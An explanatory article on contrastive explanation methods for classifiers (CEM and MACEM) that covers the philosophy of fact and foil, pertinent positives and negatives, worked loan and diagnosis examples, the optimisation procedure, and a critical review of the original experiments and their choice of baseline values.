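# Contrastive explanation methods for classifiers and their use in explainability toolkits

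## Classifiers, explanations and the question "why this rather than that?"

A contrastive explanation explains a decision by comparing it with another that could have been made instead. For a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes, it identifies the input features that were enough for the assigned class and the absent features whose presence would have changed it. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, introduced the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM), which computes both. Most of the team worked at IBM Research, and programmers can now run CEM from AI Explainability 360, IBM's Python library of explanation tools, and from other toolkits. Philosophers of science were already debating the underlying question, "why this rather than that?", by 1980. The names of CEM's two outputs come from medicine.

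### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that scores an input for each of several classes and predicts the class with the highest score. The input may be an image, a sentence or a row in a spreadsheet, and its individual values (pixels, words, columns) are its features. The scores are often probabilities, but Dhurandhar and colleagues accept any function that returns one score per class.

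Suppose a lender has a classifier with three features: an applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of payments the applicant has missed. It has three classes, and their scores are:

- approve: income − debt − 5 × missed payments
- refer to a loan officer: 22 − 5 × missed payments
- refuse: 10

These numbers are made up and small enough to check by hand. Normally a training procedure would set them from past cases. One applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 30 and three missed payments. The table gives her scores and the scores she would get with one feature changed.

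| Applicant | Approve | Refer | Refuse | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As she applied | −5 | 7 | 10 | refuse |
| Debt of 14 instead of 30 | 11 | 7 | 10 | approve |
| Two missed payments instead of three | 0 | 12 | 10 | refer |
| No missed payments | 10 | 22 | 10 | refer |

If her debt falls gradually while everything else stays the same, her approval score rises steadily. The prediction remains "refuse" until her debt reaches 15, where the approval and refusal scores tie at 10. Below 15, the prediction is "approve". The decision boundary is made up of inputs like this one, where the two highest scores are equal.

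### Kinds of explanation, kinds of access

CEM gives local explanations, which each concern one prediction, such as this applicant's refusal. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole, for example that in the lender's classifier each missed payment takes five points off both approval and referral for every applicant.

Anyone who can read the three formulas can see how the model reached the refusal, so the model is directly interpretable. A neural network with millions of weights can't be read this way, so its builders train it first and then run a separate procedure to explain what it does. This kind of explanation is called post-hoc. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses "explanation" in roughly this sense. He defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats explanation as one way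 to achieve it. Another way is to build models whose decisions are easier to follow. He distinguishes interpretability and explanation from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but may leave out how the system reached it. For example, a lender could justify the refusal with default statistics that played no part in the calculation.

Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method can only submit inputs and receive predictions. A white-box method can also use the model's internals, including its gradients, which are the rates at which each score changes as each feature changes. For example, a white-box method can directly compute that the gradient of the approval score with respect to debt is −1. A black-box method that receives scores can estimate this gradient by resubmitting the application with a debt of 29, which raises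 the approval score from −5 to −4. If the method receives only the predicted class, the same query still returns "refuse", so it has to try smaller debts until the class changes. Black-box methods work on models that their owners keep closed, but the search can take many queries.

These labels are in everyday use. For example, the developers of Alibi, an open-source Python library, have a table that marks each method as local or global and as black-box or white-box. The web notes *Contrastive explanations* reproduce this table.

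### Fact and foil

When the refused applicant asks why, a complete answer would list every feature and every weight. *Contrastive explanations* discusses the similar case of a refused mortgage and points out that a long list of small contributions is no use to the customer, who wants to know what minimal change would have got the loan.

Philosophers usually read "why P?" as short for "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact, the thing that happened, and Q is the foil, the thing that did not. The terms "fact" and "foil" are Peter Lipton's. Bas van Fraassen had already argued in 1980 that a why-question comes with a contrast class, a set of alternatives that the context usually makes obvious, and that a good answer favours the fact over the other members of the set. *Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) traces the notion to Lipton, but van Fraassen's account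 is about a decade older. The lender's contrast class is easy to write down because a classifier has a fixed list of classes: approve, refer, refuse.

The correct explanation depends on the foil. The classifier predicted refusal rather than referral because of the applicant's third missed payment. Her debt is irrelevant to this contrast because it appears in neither of those two scores. The classifier predicted refusal rather than approval because of her debt relative to her income. The missed payments did lower her approval score, but a spotless record would only have brought approval level with refusal, and referral would have scored higher than both. An applicant who hoped for approval and heard only about the missed payments would mend her record and still not be approved.

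It is harder to say what makes an answer favour the fact over the foil. Statistics alone are not enough, because nearly everyone gets over a cold whether they take vitamin C or nothing. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton looks for a cause instead, and reaches his own proposal by rejecting two others.

One proposal is to explain P by itself and then note that P ruled out Q. If that were enough, whatever explained the refusal would explain it equally well against every foil, and the loan example shows that it does not. The other proposal, from David Lewis, is to cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. On this account, the invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton replies by supposing that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's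 test, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

So Lipton asks for an actual difference. The explanation must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the case of not-Q, a requirement now known as the Difference Condition. The invitation from Monash explains the choice only if Oxford sent none. Lipton admits that the condition depends heavily on what counts as "corresponding". The fact that Cambridge sent no invitation is clearly irrelevant, but he has no general rule to explain why.

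The condition works best with two real cases to compare. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of a small rule-based hiring system that selects Alice for interview but not Bob. To get an interview, a candidate must have a publication in a journal and be qualified, either by leading a research group or by holding funding. Alice meets all of these criteria. Bob has no group or funding, and he published somewhere that the system does not list as a journal. Separate explanations of the two results can cite different factors, for example that Alice got her interview because she leads a group and Bob missed his because he lacks funding. A contrastive explanation compares them on the same factors by stating that only Alice has funding and that her publication, unlike his, is in a journal.

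In the loan example, there is only one application and no second real case to compare it with. Lipton concedes that his condition is of little use for questions of this kind, such as why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell. For these he suggests asking how the past would have had to be different for the foil to occur. That question is very vague on its own, because a debt below 15, an income above 55 or any number of combinations of changes would have led to approval. A specific foil removes some of the vagueness by fixing which other outcome is at issue, and when the foil is a second real case, whatever the two cases share also stays fixed. With a single input, the method's designer has to decide what to hold fixed, and CEM is designed to look for minimal sets of features.

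(The word "counterfactual" causes trouble here, because some authors use it for the foil. Miller reserves it for the hypothetical case in which the cause is missing. In the loan example approval is the foil, and the application with a debt of 14 is the counterfactual.)

### Do people really ask this way?

Lipton argues for contrastive questions partly on practical grounds. He imagines that the owner of a car blowing black smoke receives a full scientific derivation of the smoke from laws and conditions. Many of the causes in that derivation also make the car run, so removing one might just stop the engine. An explanation of why the car is smoking rather than running normally identifies the fault.

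Miller brought the idea to computer scientists, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. The first of his four main findings is that people look for explanations relative to some foil. He adds that a contrastive question is usually easier to answer than a request for a full explanation. Six legs are enough to explain why an arthropod is a beetle and not a spider, whereas a full explanation of why it is a beetle would also have to mention its eyes, its wings and its lack of a stinger. He criticises most earlier AI work on contrastive questions for giving two complete explanations, one for each outcome, which loses this advantage.

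Most of this evidence concerns how people explain everyday events and each other's behaviour. Miller extends it to software by analogy, arguing that people who are used to contrastive explanations will find them more natural from a machine too. This is a reasonable guess, and it has some direct support. In user studies of applications that adapt to their surroundings, Lim and Dey found that users often asked "why not?" None of this work tests whether any particular algorithm gives people the explanation they asked for.

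Philosophers also disagree about whether every why-question has a foil. According to Miller, Van Bouwel and Weber argue that some do not, because someone who is simply curious about how a thing came to be wants the unbroken causal story and has no alternative in mind. The usual reply is that the foil is unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean rather than leave it shut, rather than open the window, or rather than let Michael do it, and listeners generally work out which from tone and circumstance. "Because she was hot" answers the first of these, but it wouldn't help someone who had expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot explains that just as well. Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* surveys both positions and describes a third, which holds that the disagreement is only about wording.

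The reply seems right about Elizabeth but too hasty as a general rule. An auditor can reasonably ask how the lender's classifier processes an application step by step, and a contrastive explanation won't answer that question, whatever foil is chosen. The objection hardly matters for the refused applicant, because she has an alternative in mind and it is one of the lender's classes.

It does matter to the applicant who picks the foil. Miller reports Lipton's argument that a proper answer to "why P rather than not-P?" would have to give all the causes of P, so using not-P as the default foil would not shorten the explanation. Existing methods commonly use the nearest class that would change the decision, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out, when the foil should be whatever the person expected. With two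 classes there is only one possible foil, but with three, a method that picks referral will tell the applicant that her missed payments kept her from being referred, when she wanted to know what kept her from being approved.

### Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives in medicine

Doctors face a contrast class whenever several illnesses fit the same complaint. Dhurandhar and colleagues took the terms "pertinent positive" and "pertinent negative" from medicine and criminology. A pertinent positive is a factor whose presence supports the conclusion, and a pertinent negative is one whose absence supports it. In their example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, so the likely diagnosis is flu rather than pneumonia.

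Here, flu is the fact and pneumonia is the foil. The cough, cold and fever are the pertinent positives, but they fit both illnesses. The absence of sputum and chills points to flu rather than pneumonia, so these missing symptoms are the pertinent negatives. The patient also has no rash or broken leg, but a doctor has no reason to mention this because it does not help to tell the two illnesses apart.

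The example also has a complication that applies to classifiers. Dhurandhar and colleagues describe a pertinent positive as minimally sufficient for the conclusion, but a cough, a cold and a fever are sufficient for flu only if the patient has no other symptoms. If the patient also has sputum and chills, the diagnosis is pneumonia.

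## Pertinent positives and pertinent negatives

A classifier needs a value for every feature, so a doctor who uses one can't leave sputum and chills blank. To test whether a cough, a cold and a fever are enough for flu, she has to enter something for the other symptoms, and zero is the natural choice. Dhurandhar and colleagues build both of their definitions on this step. They give every feature a base value, which stands for "absent" or "no information". In MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the base value of a pixel is black, like the background, and any brighter pixel counts as present. (Few other kinds of data have such an obvious background.)

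A pertinent positive is a minimal part of the input that receives the same class when everything else has its base value. A pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the input's class. These definitions remove the difficulty with the flu patient, because the cough, cold and fever have to be sufficient only when all other symptoms are at zero. For a handwritten 3 in the paper, the pertinent positive is a set of bright pixels that still looks like a 3. The pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the 3 into a 5.

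Part of an input can include a fraction of a feature's value, such as half of a pixel's brightness. Dhurandhar and colleagues write the allowed parts and additions as if they were set operations, and a NeurIPS referee asked how these apply to continuous values. Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.cem*, the version of CEM in the Alibi library, uses a concrete rule based on how far each feature is from its base value. In a search for a pertinent negative, features may only move further from their base values than they were in the original input, while in a search for a pertinent positive they may only move closer.

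That leaves the word "minimal", which CEM defines by a cost.

### The two optimisation problems

Let x₀ be the input, t₀ its predicted class, and Pred(x, i) the score of class i for an input x. The unknown is δ, a list with one amount per feature. For the pertinent negative, δ is what CEM adds to the input, and the algorithm looks for the allowed addition that minimises

c · f_neg(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

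where

f_neg(δ) = max{ Pred(x₀ + δ, t₀) − max over i ≠ t₀ of Pred(x₀ + δ, i), −κ }.

For the pertinent positive, δ is the part of the input that CEM keeps, and the algorithm minimises

c · f_pos(δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖δ − AE(δ)‖₂²

where

f_pos(δ) = max{ max over i ≠ t₀ of Pred(δ, i) − Pred(δ, t₀), −κ }.

The weights c, β and γ and the margin κ are all zero or more, and the user sets them.

The function f_neg is a hinge loss. The difference inside its braces is the original class's lead over its closest rival. Any addition that narrows this lead lowers the loss, until the rival is ahead by κ. Beyond that point the loss stays at −κ, so κ sets how decisive the change of class has to be. The search determines the foil, because the rival is whichever other class scores highest. The refused loan applicant could not use this formula to ask specifically about approval. In f_pos the two scores swap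 places because the original class has to stay ahead, and the classifier scores δ by itself on an otherwise blank input.

The next two terms keep δ small. ‖δ‖₁, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the changes, and ‖δ‖₂², the L2 penalty, is the sum of their squares. Suppose one candidate brightens a single pixel by 1 and another brightens ten pixels by 0.1 each. Both have an L1 penalty of 1, but their L2 penalties are 1 and 0.1, so the L2 penalty alone would favour small changes to many pixels. The L1 penalty works against this because it grows at the same rate however small the change is. If changing a feature affects the class too little to offset that growth, the feature's entry in δ stays at exactly zero. Statisticians call the combination of penalties an elastic net and use it to select a few features out of many. Raising β generally leaves fewer features in the explanation.

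The last term contains an autoencoder, AE, which is a neural network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it. The one for MNIST compresses a 28 × 28 pixel image to a 14 × 14 grid. Because the network trains on real digits, it should reconstruct a plausible digit well and a strange pattern badly, so the reconstruction error roughly measures how unnatural the candidate is. Dhurandhar and colleagues include this term only when they have a good autoencoder. Otherwise they set γ to zero, for example when the dataset is too small to train one or when any combination of feature values makes sense.

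The autoencoder matters because CEM derives from adversarial attacks, which alter an input slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that a network misclassifies it. Pin-Yu Chen, one of CEM's two lead authors, had earlier worked on one such attack, *EAD* (2017), which uses the same elastic net. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), EAD generalises an older attack by Carlini and Wagner, which is the special case with β = 0. Attacks may brighten some pixels and darken others at the same time, whereas CEM may only add pixels for a pertinent negative and only remove them for a pertinent positive. This restriction makes the result easier to put into words, but the added pixels could still be meaningless specks, which the autoencoder is there to prevent.

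### Flu or pneumonia, by hand

Both problems have exact solutions for a classifier simple enough. Suppose that the features are cough, fever and sputum, each between 0 and 1 with a base value of 0, and that the flu score exceeds the pneumonia score by

2 × cough + fever − 3 × sputum − 1.5.

The numbers in this example are invented. A patient with a full cough, a full fever and no sputum, written as (1, 1, 0), has a margin of 2 + 1 − 0 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the classifier predicts flu. The example uses no autoencoder and sets κ to 0.3.

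The simplest approach is to treat the change of class as a constraint on δ and minimise only the two penalties. In *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2020) set up both problems with the class as a constraint, which removes the weight c.

For the pertinent negative, cough and fever are already at their maximum, so the only possible addition is sputum. The margin becomes 1.5 − 3 × sputum, and it has to fall to −0.3 or lower. That takes sputum of at least 0.6. Both penalties grow with the amount, so the answer is exactly 0.6. The patient has flu rather than pneumonia because there is no sputum, and a moderate amount would have reversed the diagnosis. (At 0.5 the two illnesses tie, and κ accounts for the other 0.1.)

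The pertinent positive can keep some of the cough and some of the fever. With sputum at zero, 2 × cough + fever − 1.5 must be at least 0.3, so 2 × cough + fever must be at least 1.8. Keeping more than necessary only adds cost, so the cheapest solution has fever = 1.8 − 2 × cough. The cost is then

β(1.8 − cough) + cough² + (1.8 − 2 × cough)².

Its derivative is zero where 10 × cough = 7.2 + β, so cough = 0.72 + 0.1β and fever = 0.36 − 0.2β, until fever reaches zero at β = 1.8.

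| β | Cough kept | Fever kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| 1.8 or more | 0.90 | 0 |

Every row satisfies the condition exactly. For example, 2 × 0.73 + 0.34 = 1.8. At β = 0.1, the pair has a penalty of about 0.76 and a cough of 0.9 alone has a penalty of 0.90, so the explanation mentions both symptoms. At β = 1.8, the penalties are about 2.57 for the same pair and 2.43 for the cough alone, so the explanation mentions only the cough. Whether a fever belongs to the "minimal" reason for the diagnosis therefore depends on β, a setting unrelated to the patient or the classifier.

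This is also a problem for the paper's claim that pertinent positives are both necessary and sufficient. At β = 0.1 the fever is part of the pertinent positive, but it can't be necessary, because a strong enough cough leads to the same classification without it.

The amounts are odd too. The patient's cough has a value of 1, but the explanation gives it as 0.9. Artelt and Hammer noticed that L1 penalties shrink the features they keep, so they add a second phase. The first phase finds which features can be zero, and the second moves the remaining features as close as possible to their original values. Here it would restore the cough to 1. They tested this method on four small benchmark datasets with three kinds of classifier. With logistic regression, the average distance between the kept features and their original values fell from 0.62 to 0.01 on the Iris flower data but did not improve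 on the breast cancer data.

The invented classifier gives a patient with no symptoms a margin of −1.5, which means pneumonia. So for every patient it diagnoses with pneumonia, the pertinent positive, which is the smallest part of the input that still gets that diagnosis, is empty. Because an empty pertinent positive is uninformative, Artelt and Hammer suggest either giving only the pertinent negative in such cases or forcing some features to stay.

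### How the algorithm searches

A neural network has no formula that anyone could solve in this way. CEM therefore puts the class condition back into the cost, with the weight c, and lowers the cost in small steps. It uses projected FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, which suits costs with an L1 penalty. That penalty has a corner at zero, where it has no gradient, so the method handles it separately and collects all the other terms in a smooth part, g. (The formula for g in the paper also omits c, presumably by mistake, since the objective and Seldon's code both have it.)

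The search starts with δ and a helper point y at zero. One round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of g at y and move against it. The step size, α, sets how far.
2. Shrink every entry towards zero by β. Entries no larger than β become exactly zero.
3. Project the result onto the allowed range, so that a pertinent negative only adds and a pertinent positive only keeps what was there. This is the new δ.
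4. Set the next y slightly beyond the new δ, in the direction of the last change. The extra distance is 0 after the first round, a quarter of the last change after the second and two-fifths after the third, and the fraction approaches 1 later. This momentum speeds up the search.

Dhurandhar and colleagues run 1,000 rounds with β = 0.1 and a step size that starts at 0.01 and slowly decreases. The following values for the flu patient's pertinent negative use these settings with κ = 0.3 and c = 10, and ignore the tiny decrease in step size over the first few rounds. Sputum starts at zero, where its gradient is −3 × 10 = −30, so the first step moves it to 0.3 and shrinking brings it back to 0.2. The second round ends at 0.40 and the third at 0.64, where the diagnosis has changed by more than the required margin. Beyond 0.6 the hinge is flat and only the penalties act, so the fourth round ends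 at 0.62. The fifth falls to 0.50, just short of changing the diagnosis. Later rounds keep crossing 0.6, and the algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest L1 and L2 penalty among those that met the class condition.

The value c = 10 came from a search that starts at 0.1 and tries nine values in all. If no round meets the class condition, the next run multiplies c by ten. If one does, the next run can lower c to give the penalties more influence. The paper's account of this second case is hard to follow, but Seldon's code sets c to the midpoint between the highest value that failed and the lowest that worked. For the flu patient, 0.1 and 1 fail and 10 works, so the next value is 5.5.

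With c = 1, the search should add sputum, because the objective is 1.5 without it and −0.3 + 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.12 with sputum at 0.6. It fails because the first step is only 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 and the shrinkage subtracts up to 0.1, so sputum goes back to zero in every round. Standard FISTA shrinks by β times the step size, which would be 0.001, but CEM's published update and Seldon's code both shrink by β itself. In effect, the L1 penalty is a hundred times stronger than in the stated objective when the search begins, and the ratio grows as the steps get smaller.

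This changes the explanation as well as the search. For the pertinent positive with c = 10, the first step raises cough by 0.2 and fever by 0.1. Shrinking then subtracts 0.1 from each, so fever is back at zero after every step. The algorithm returns only cough, at roughly 0.9, although the solution that minimises the objective for β = 0.1 contains both symptoms. A large network's scores may respond so steeply to its inputs that this matters less, but CEM's output is not guaranteed to minimise the objective in the paper.

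The paper's rule for accepting candidates contains a smaller slip. It requires the hinge loss to equal zero, but the loss as printed goes down to −κ, so with κ = 0.3 a value of zero would be an exact tie between flu and pneumonia. Seldon's code adds κ inside the hinge, so zero means that the candidate has the full margin. The two versions agree when κ is 0. Seldon's *CEM*, the library's guide to the method, uses that value in its examples, following the original paper.

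Artelt and Hammer object that CEM's results have no theoretical guarantees and can be very sensitive to the penalty settings, and the flu example supports their objection. Standard solvers can solve their own version exactly for some simpler classifiers, such as linear ones, but not for deep networks. A NeurIPS referee of Dhurandhar and colleagues' paper also complained that it does not discuss how to choose c, β and γ, and that its supplement only lists the procedure. Seldon reports that the default values worked on its own simple examples and advises users to test them on their own data.

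### Handwritten digits

The 2018 paper tests CEM on three datasets, starting with MNIST. The MNIST classifier is a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters. Trained on 60,000 images, it labels 99.4% of the test images correctly.

Dhurandhar and colleagues compare CEM's output with that of LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LIME divides the image into segments and estimates how much each one matters to the prediction. LRP traces the winning score back through the network's layers and distributes it over the pixels. Both can mark a feature as negative, usually because it is present in the image and counts against the prediction, like a stray stroke that makes a 3 look less like a 3. A pertinent negative differs because it is a stroke absent from the image.

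The pertinent negatives are often easy to interpret. A horizontal line turns a 4 into a 9, a few strokes turn a 7 into a 9, and a loop turns a 1 into a 6. The autoencoder makes these strokes thicker and more like handwriting.

The autoencoder also enlarges the pertinent positives. For one image of a 2, a small piece of the tail is enough without the autoencoder, but with it the explanation includes a much thicker tail and more of the curve. Dhurandhar and colleagues prefer the larger version because it is easier to interpret, and they report that the classifier is equally confident in both. But if the small piece is enough for the network to classify the image as a 2, it describes the network's requirements better than the larger version, which is closer to what a person needs. Someone checking whether the network recognises digits sensibly would learn more from the small piece, and the explanation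 produced with the autoencoder doesn't show that this piece is enough.

No outside judges rated any of these images. The referee who questioned the settings called the statements about the autoencoder quite subjective and wanted a quantitative evaluation with several people. Another referee asked for an established numerical test, such as covering the highlighted pixels and measuring the effect. According to that referee's final comments on the paper by Dhurandhar and colleagues, the team replied that no quantitative test for image explanations was widely accepted. The referee agreed that there was no single standard but thought the existing tests would still have helped.

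### Invoices and expert judgement

People did judge the explanations in the second experiment. A large corporation supplied a year's worth of invoices, numbering in the millions, from tens of thousands of vendors in 150 countries. The team that approves invoices had labelled each one as low, medium or high risk. Most of the features are signs of higher or lower risk, such as whether the vendor is registered with the company, has only a PO box, or appears on a US government list of suspect businesses. A three-layer neural network trained on these data correctly predicted the label for 91.6% of the invoices held out from training.

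One medium-risk invoice was for fraud-prone goods from a registered vendor in a high-risk country. CEM's pertinent positive consisted of the vendor's registration and the type of goods. Its pertinent negative was the vendor being on the government list, which would have made the invoice high risk. An expert agreed with both and added that the company would certainly have blocked an invoice from a listed vendor. The search contrasted medium risk with high risk rather than low risk because high risk was closer.

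Dhurandhar and colleagues drew 15 invoices at random from each predicted class and asked experts whether the highlighted features were suitable for producing the classification.

| Method | Pertinent positives accepted | Pertinent negatives accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 90.3% | 94.7% |
| LRP | 88.2% | no equivalent |
| LIME | 86.6% | no equivalent |

These percentages are hard to reconcile with 45 invoices. If each invoice got a single yes or no, 40 acceptances would be 88.9%, 41 would be 91.1%, 42 would be 93.3% and 43 would be 95.6%, so neither of CEM's figures would be possible, nor would LRP's. Perhaps several experts voted on each invoice, or perhaps they judged the features one at a time, but the paper doesn't report how many experts there were or how their answers were combined.

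CEM's advantage is slight however it is counted. On 45 invoices, it leads LRP by about one invoice and LIME by less than two. One referee doubted that the difference was statistically significant and remarked that the experts seemed to like everything they saw. The comparison is also awkward because LIME and LRP don't look for minimal sufficient sets. Dhurandhar and colleagues used the features that these methods scored as positive in place of pertinent positives, but found no good substitute for the pertinent negatives, so there is nothing to compare the 94.7% with.

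An expert who accepts an explanation is judging whether it would be a good reason to call the invoice risky, not whether the network used it. For a company that wants its staff to work with the system, acceptance may matter most, and the result is mildly encouraging. As another referee pointed out, the dataset does not appear to be public, so other researchers can't easily repeat the test.

### Brain scans

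The third experiment used scans of resting brain activity from 293 people, 147 with a diagnosis of autism and 146 without, from a public collection called ABIDE I. Each person's data form a 200 × 200 table of how strongly the activity in each pair of brain regions is correlated, with negative correlations left out. A single-layer neural network predicts from this table whether the person is autistic.

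The network classifies people as autistic or not with 61.17% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for answering "autistic" every time. Dhurandhar and colleagues state that 61.17% matches the best results available at the time, which may well be true, but the network still misclassifies nearly four people in ten.

The analysis located the pertinent connections in ten randomly chosen people, five of whom the network had classified as autistic and five as typical. For four of the five classified as autistic, the pertinent positives fell "mostly" in the brain's visual network, which here means with a probability above 0.26. For all five, the pertinent negatives tended to involve the default mode network, a group of regions that is active when a person is at rest. The pattern was reversed in the five classified as typical. LRP also highlighted the default mode network in the typical group, but it highlighted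 the visual network in only two of the five people in the autistic group.

The paper concludes that CEM is better than LRP at finding this information, because its results agree with earlier research that reported too much connectivity in the visual network of autistic people and too little in the default mode network. Part of the comparison rests on four people against two. Even with more people, the argument would have a gap, because CEM is supposed to explain what the classifier does, and a classifier that is wrong so often has evidently not learned much of what separates the two groups. A faithful explanation of its decisions could easily disagree with the neuroscience. If an explanation does agree, the network may have learned something real, or the agreement may be a coincidence among ten people. The paper also suggests that CEM's features could help reduce errors in diagnosis, but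 no experiment in it tests this.

The referees had little information about how the team evaluated the results. One noted that the description seemed to consist of a single phrase about the help of domain experts.

### "100% effective"

On all three datasets, Dhurandhar and colleagues fed every pertinent positive into the classifier on its own, and every pertinent negative together with the original input. The pertinent positives always kept the original class, and the pertinent negatives always changed it. Their strongest-sounding claim is that the explanations are "100% effective", and they conclude that users can trust the method to produce informative ones.

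But the algorithm only accepts a candidate if the hinge loss shows that it has the required effect on the class. Running the accepted candidates through the same classifier again repeats a test they have already passed, so a failure would point to a bug. One referee made the milder point that some of the behaviour was to be expected from the design.

How often the search fails to find an explanation would be a more useful figure. Seldon's code prints a warning when it finds no pertinent positive or negative. If the 2018 team counted such failures, 100% means that the search succeeded on every input they tried, but they don't give the number of inputs or mention failures. They say only that one can "almost always" find both kinds of explanation.

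Changing the class also doesn't show that a pertinent negative is a good explanation, because a successful adversarial attack changes the class too. *EAD* reports that its attacks made networks trained on MNIST and on two collections of photographs misclassify images as successfully as the best attacks then known, but nobody presented those altered images as explanations.

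## What counts as an absent feature

CEM's additions and removals both depend on a value that means "absent", and the 2018 paper uses zero for every feature. Zero works for black pixels, but it doesn't mean "absent" for a loan applicant's age or income. Every applicant has an age, and an age of zero would mean a newborn. An income of zero is important information for a lender.

Even where zero is a natural choice, the classifier still has to assign a blank input to some class. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* that explanations of images usually treat a blank image as containing no information, although a classifier may be very confident about its class. In the flu example, the classifier assigns the blank patient to the pneumonia class, which is why every pneumonia patient's pertinent positive was empty.

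Every classifier has this problem with one of its classes. The classifier assigns the blank input to some class, and other inputs in that class would stay in it even with all their features removed. Changing the base values can only move the problem to another class. A large κ can hide it. With κ at 2 instead of 0.3, the blank input's lead of 1.5 is no longer enough, so a pneumonia patient's pertinent positive has to include sputum of about 0.17, even though the classifier would have predicted pneumonia without it.

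An empty pertinent positive still shows that pneumonia is the classifier's default diagnosis, which an auditor would want to know.

### Typical values in place of zero

The 2019 paper introduces the Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations Method (MACEM), a version of CEM for tabular data that gives each feature its own base value. As in Seldon's code, no feature may be further from its base value in a pertinent positive than in the original input, or closer to it in a pertinent negative. MACEM's objectives are like CEM's, except that the penalties for a pertinent positive measure its distance from the base values instead of from zero, and an optional estimate of how probable the example is replaces the autoencoder.

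Ideally, the user sets the base values. If the user doesn't, MACEM uses the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical one. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues prefer the median to the mean because extreme values hardly affect it, and because it is zero when most people have a value of zero for that feature. They argue that the most common category is the least informative. For example, most people in a set of health records don't have cancer, so a cancer diagnosis is more informative than the lack of one.

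The lender's classifier shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the median applicant has an income of 50, a debt of 20 and no missed payments, while the refused applicant has an income of 40, a debt of 30 and three missed payments.

| Base income, debt and missed payments | Class of the base applicant | Pertinent positive for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | refer | just over 2.4 missed payments |
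| 50, 20, 0 | approve | all 3 missed payments, and income and debt that are together just over 5 worse than the medians |

With zeros as the baseline, her missed payments alone explain the refusal, because they would be enough to refuse someone with no income and no debt. With medians, the explanation also includes her finances, because the lender would approve an otherwise typical applicant who had missed three payments. Her application and the classifier are the same in both cases. Switching from zeros to medians also changes the class with empty pertinent positives from "refer" to "approve".

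Using medians can also rule out changes that would reverse the classifier's decision. The applicant's income is 40 and the median is 50, so MACEM's definition requires a pertinent negative to have an income at least 10 away from the median, either 40 or less or 60 or more. An income just above 55 would get her approved, but it is too close to the median to count.

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues give an example from German Credit, a public dataset of loan applications. A decision tree had rejected an applicant, and the pertinent negative was more money in the checking account, a lower instalment rate and no dependants. The last two would normally count as taking something away, but they can count as additions when the base value is a typical value, because "adding" then means becoming less typical.

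The median and the most common value are sensible defaults for the value that counts as absent, but both depend on whose data the method uses. In records from a cancer ward, the most common value is "has cancer", so the method would treat cancer as absent and good health as present. The medians of separate features may also describe a combination that no real person has. The "least interesting" value depends on who wants the explanation. A refused applicant may want a comparison with people who were approved, while a regulator may want one with all applicants.

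No base value is right for every purpose. The base value, like the foil, is part of the question being asked, so it makes sense for the user to choose it, as the IBM team recommends. An explanation that omits its base values is incomplete, because readers can't tell what values the other features were set to when the listed ones were found sufficient.

### Categories and closed models

Categories such as job types have no natural order, but CEM's search needs a scale to move along. MACEM's usual solution is to order them by how common they are. If c is the number of times a category occurs and c_max is the count for the most common one, the category's position is

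(c_max − c) / (c_max − 1).

If A occurs 11 times, B six times and C once, their positions are 0, 0.5 and 1. The search moves along this scale and rounds to the nearest category before it queries the classifier.

The scale measures only rarity. Two equally common categories get the same position, so the search can't tell them apart, and two rare ones are close together even if they have opposite effects on the prediction. Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues also describe an alternative that doesn't order the categories. It gives each category a probability and averages the classifier's scores over categories sampled with those probabilities. They consider this better grounded in theory, but it takes many more queries, so they used the frequency scale in their experiments.

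MACEM also works as a black-box method, provided that the classifier returns class probabilities. To estimate a gradient, it shifts the input by a small distance μ in a random direction, divides the change in score by μ, and multiplies the result by the direction and by the number of features. It then averages over many directions. For the lender's approval score, shifts in income, debt and missed payments alone give rates of 1, −1 and −5. Multiplying by three features gives (3, 0, 0), (0, −3, 0) and (0, 0, −15), and their average is (1, −1, −5), which is the exact gradient. Random directions only come close. (The printed formula divides by μ twice, presumably by mistake.)

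The experiments used 50 random samples per step and 100 steps, so one search takes about 5,000 queries. The paper's bound on the estimation error assumes that scores change smoothly, but the classifiers explained in the experiments are decision trees and random forests, whose scores are constant between thresholds. A shift that crosses no threshold gives an estimated gradient of zero, so the search has no direction to move in unless μ is fairly large.

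### Five datasets

Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues tested MACEM on five datasets: German Credit (1,000 cases), FICO credit data (10,459 cases), 10,000 objects from a sky survey, 310 patients with or without spinal conditions, and 476 molecules that people had rated for pleasantness of smell. Each molecule has 4,869 features, all with a base value of zero. For every dataset, they trained a decision tree and a forest of 100 trees, and compared MACEM with LIME.

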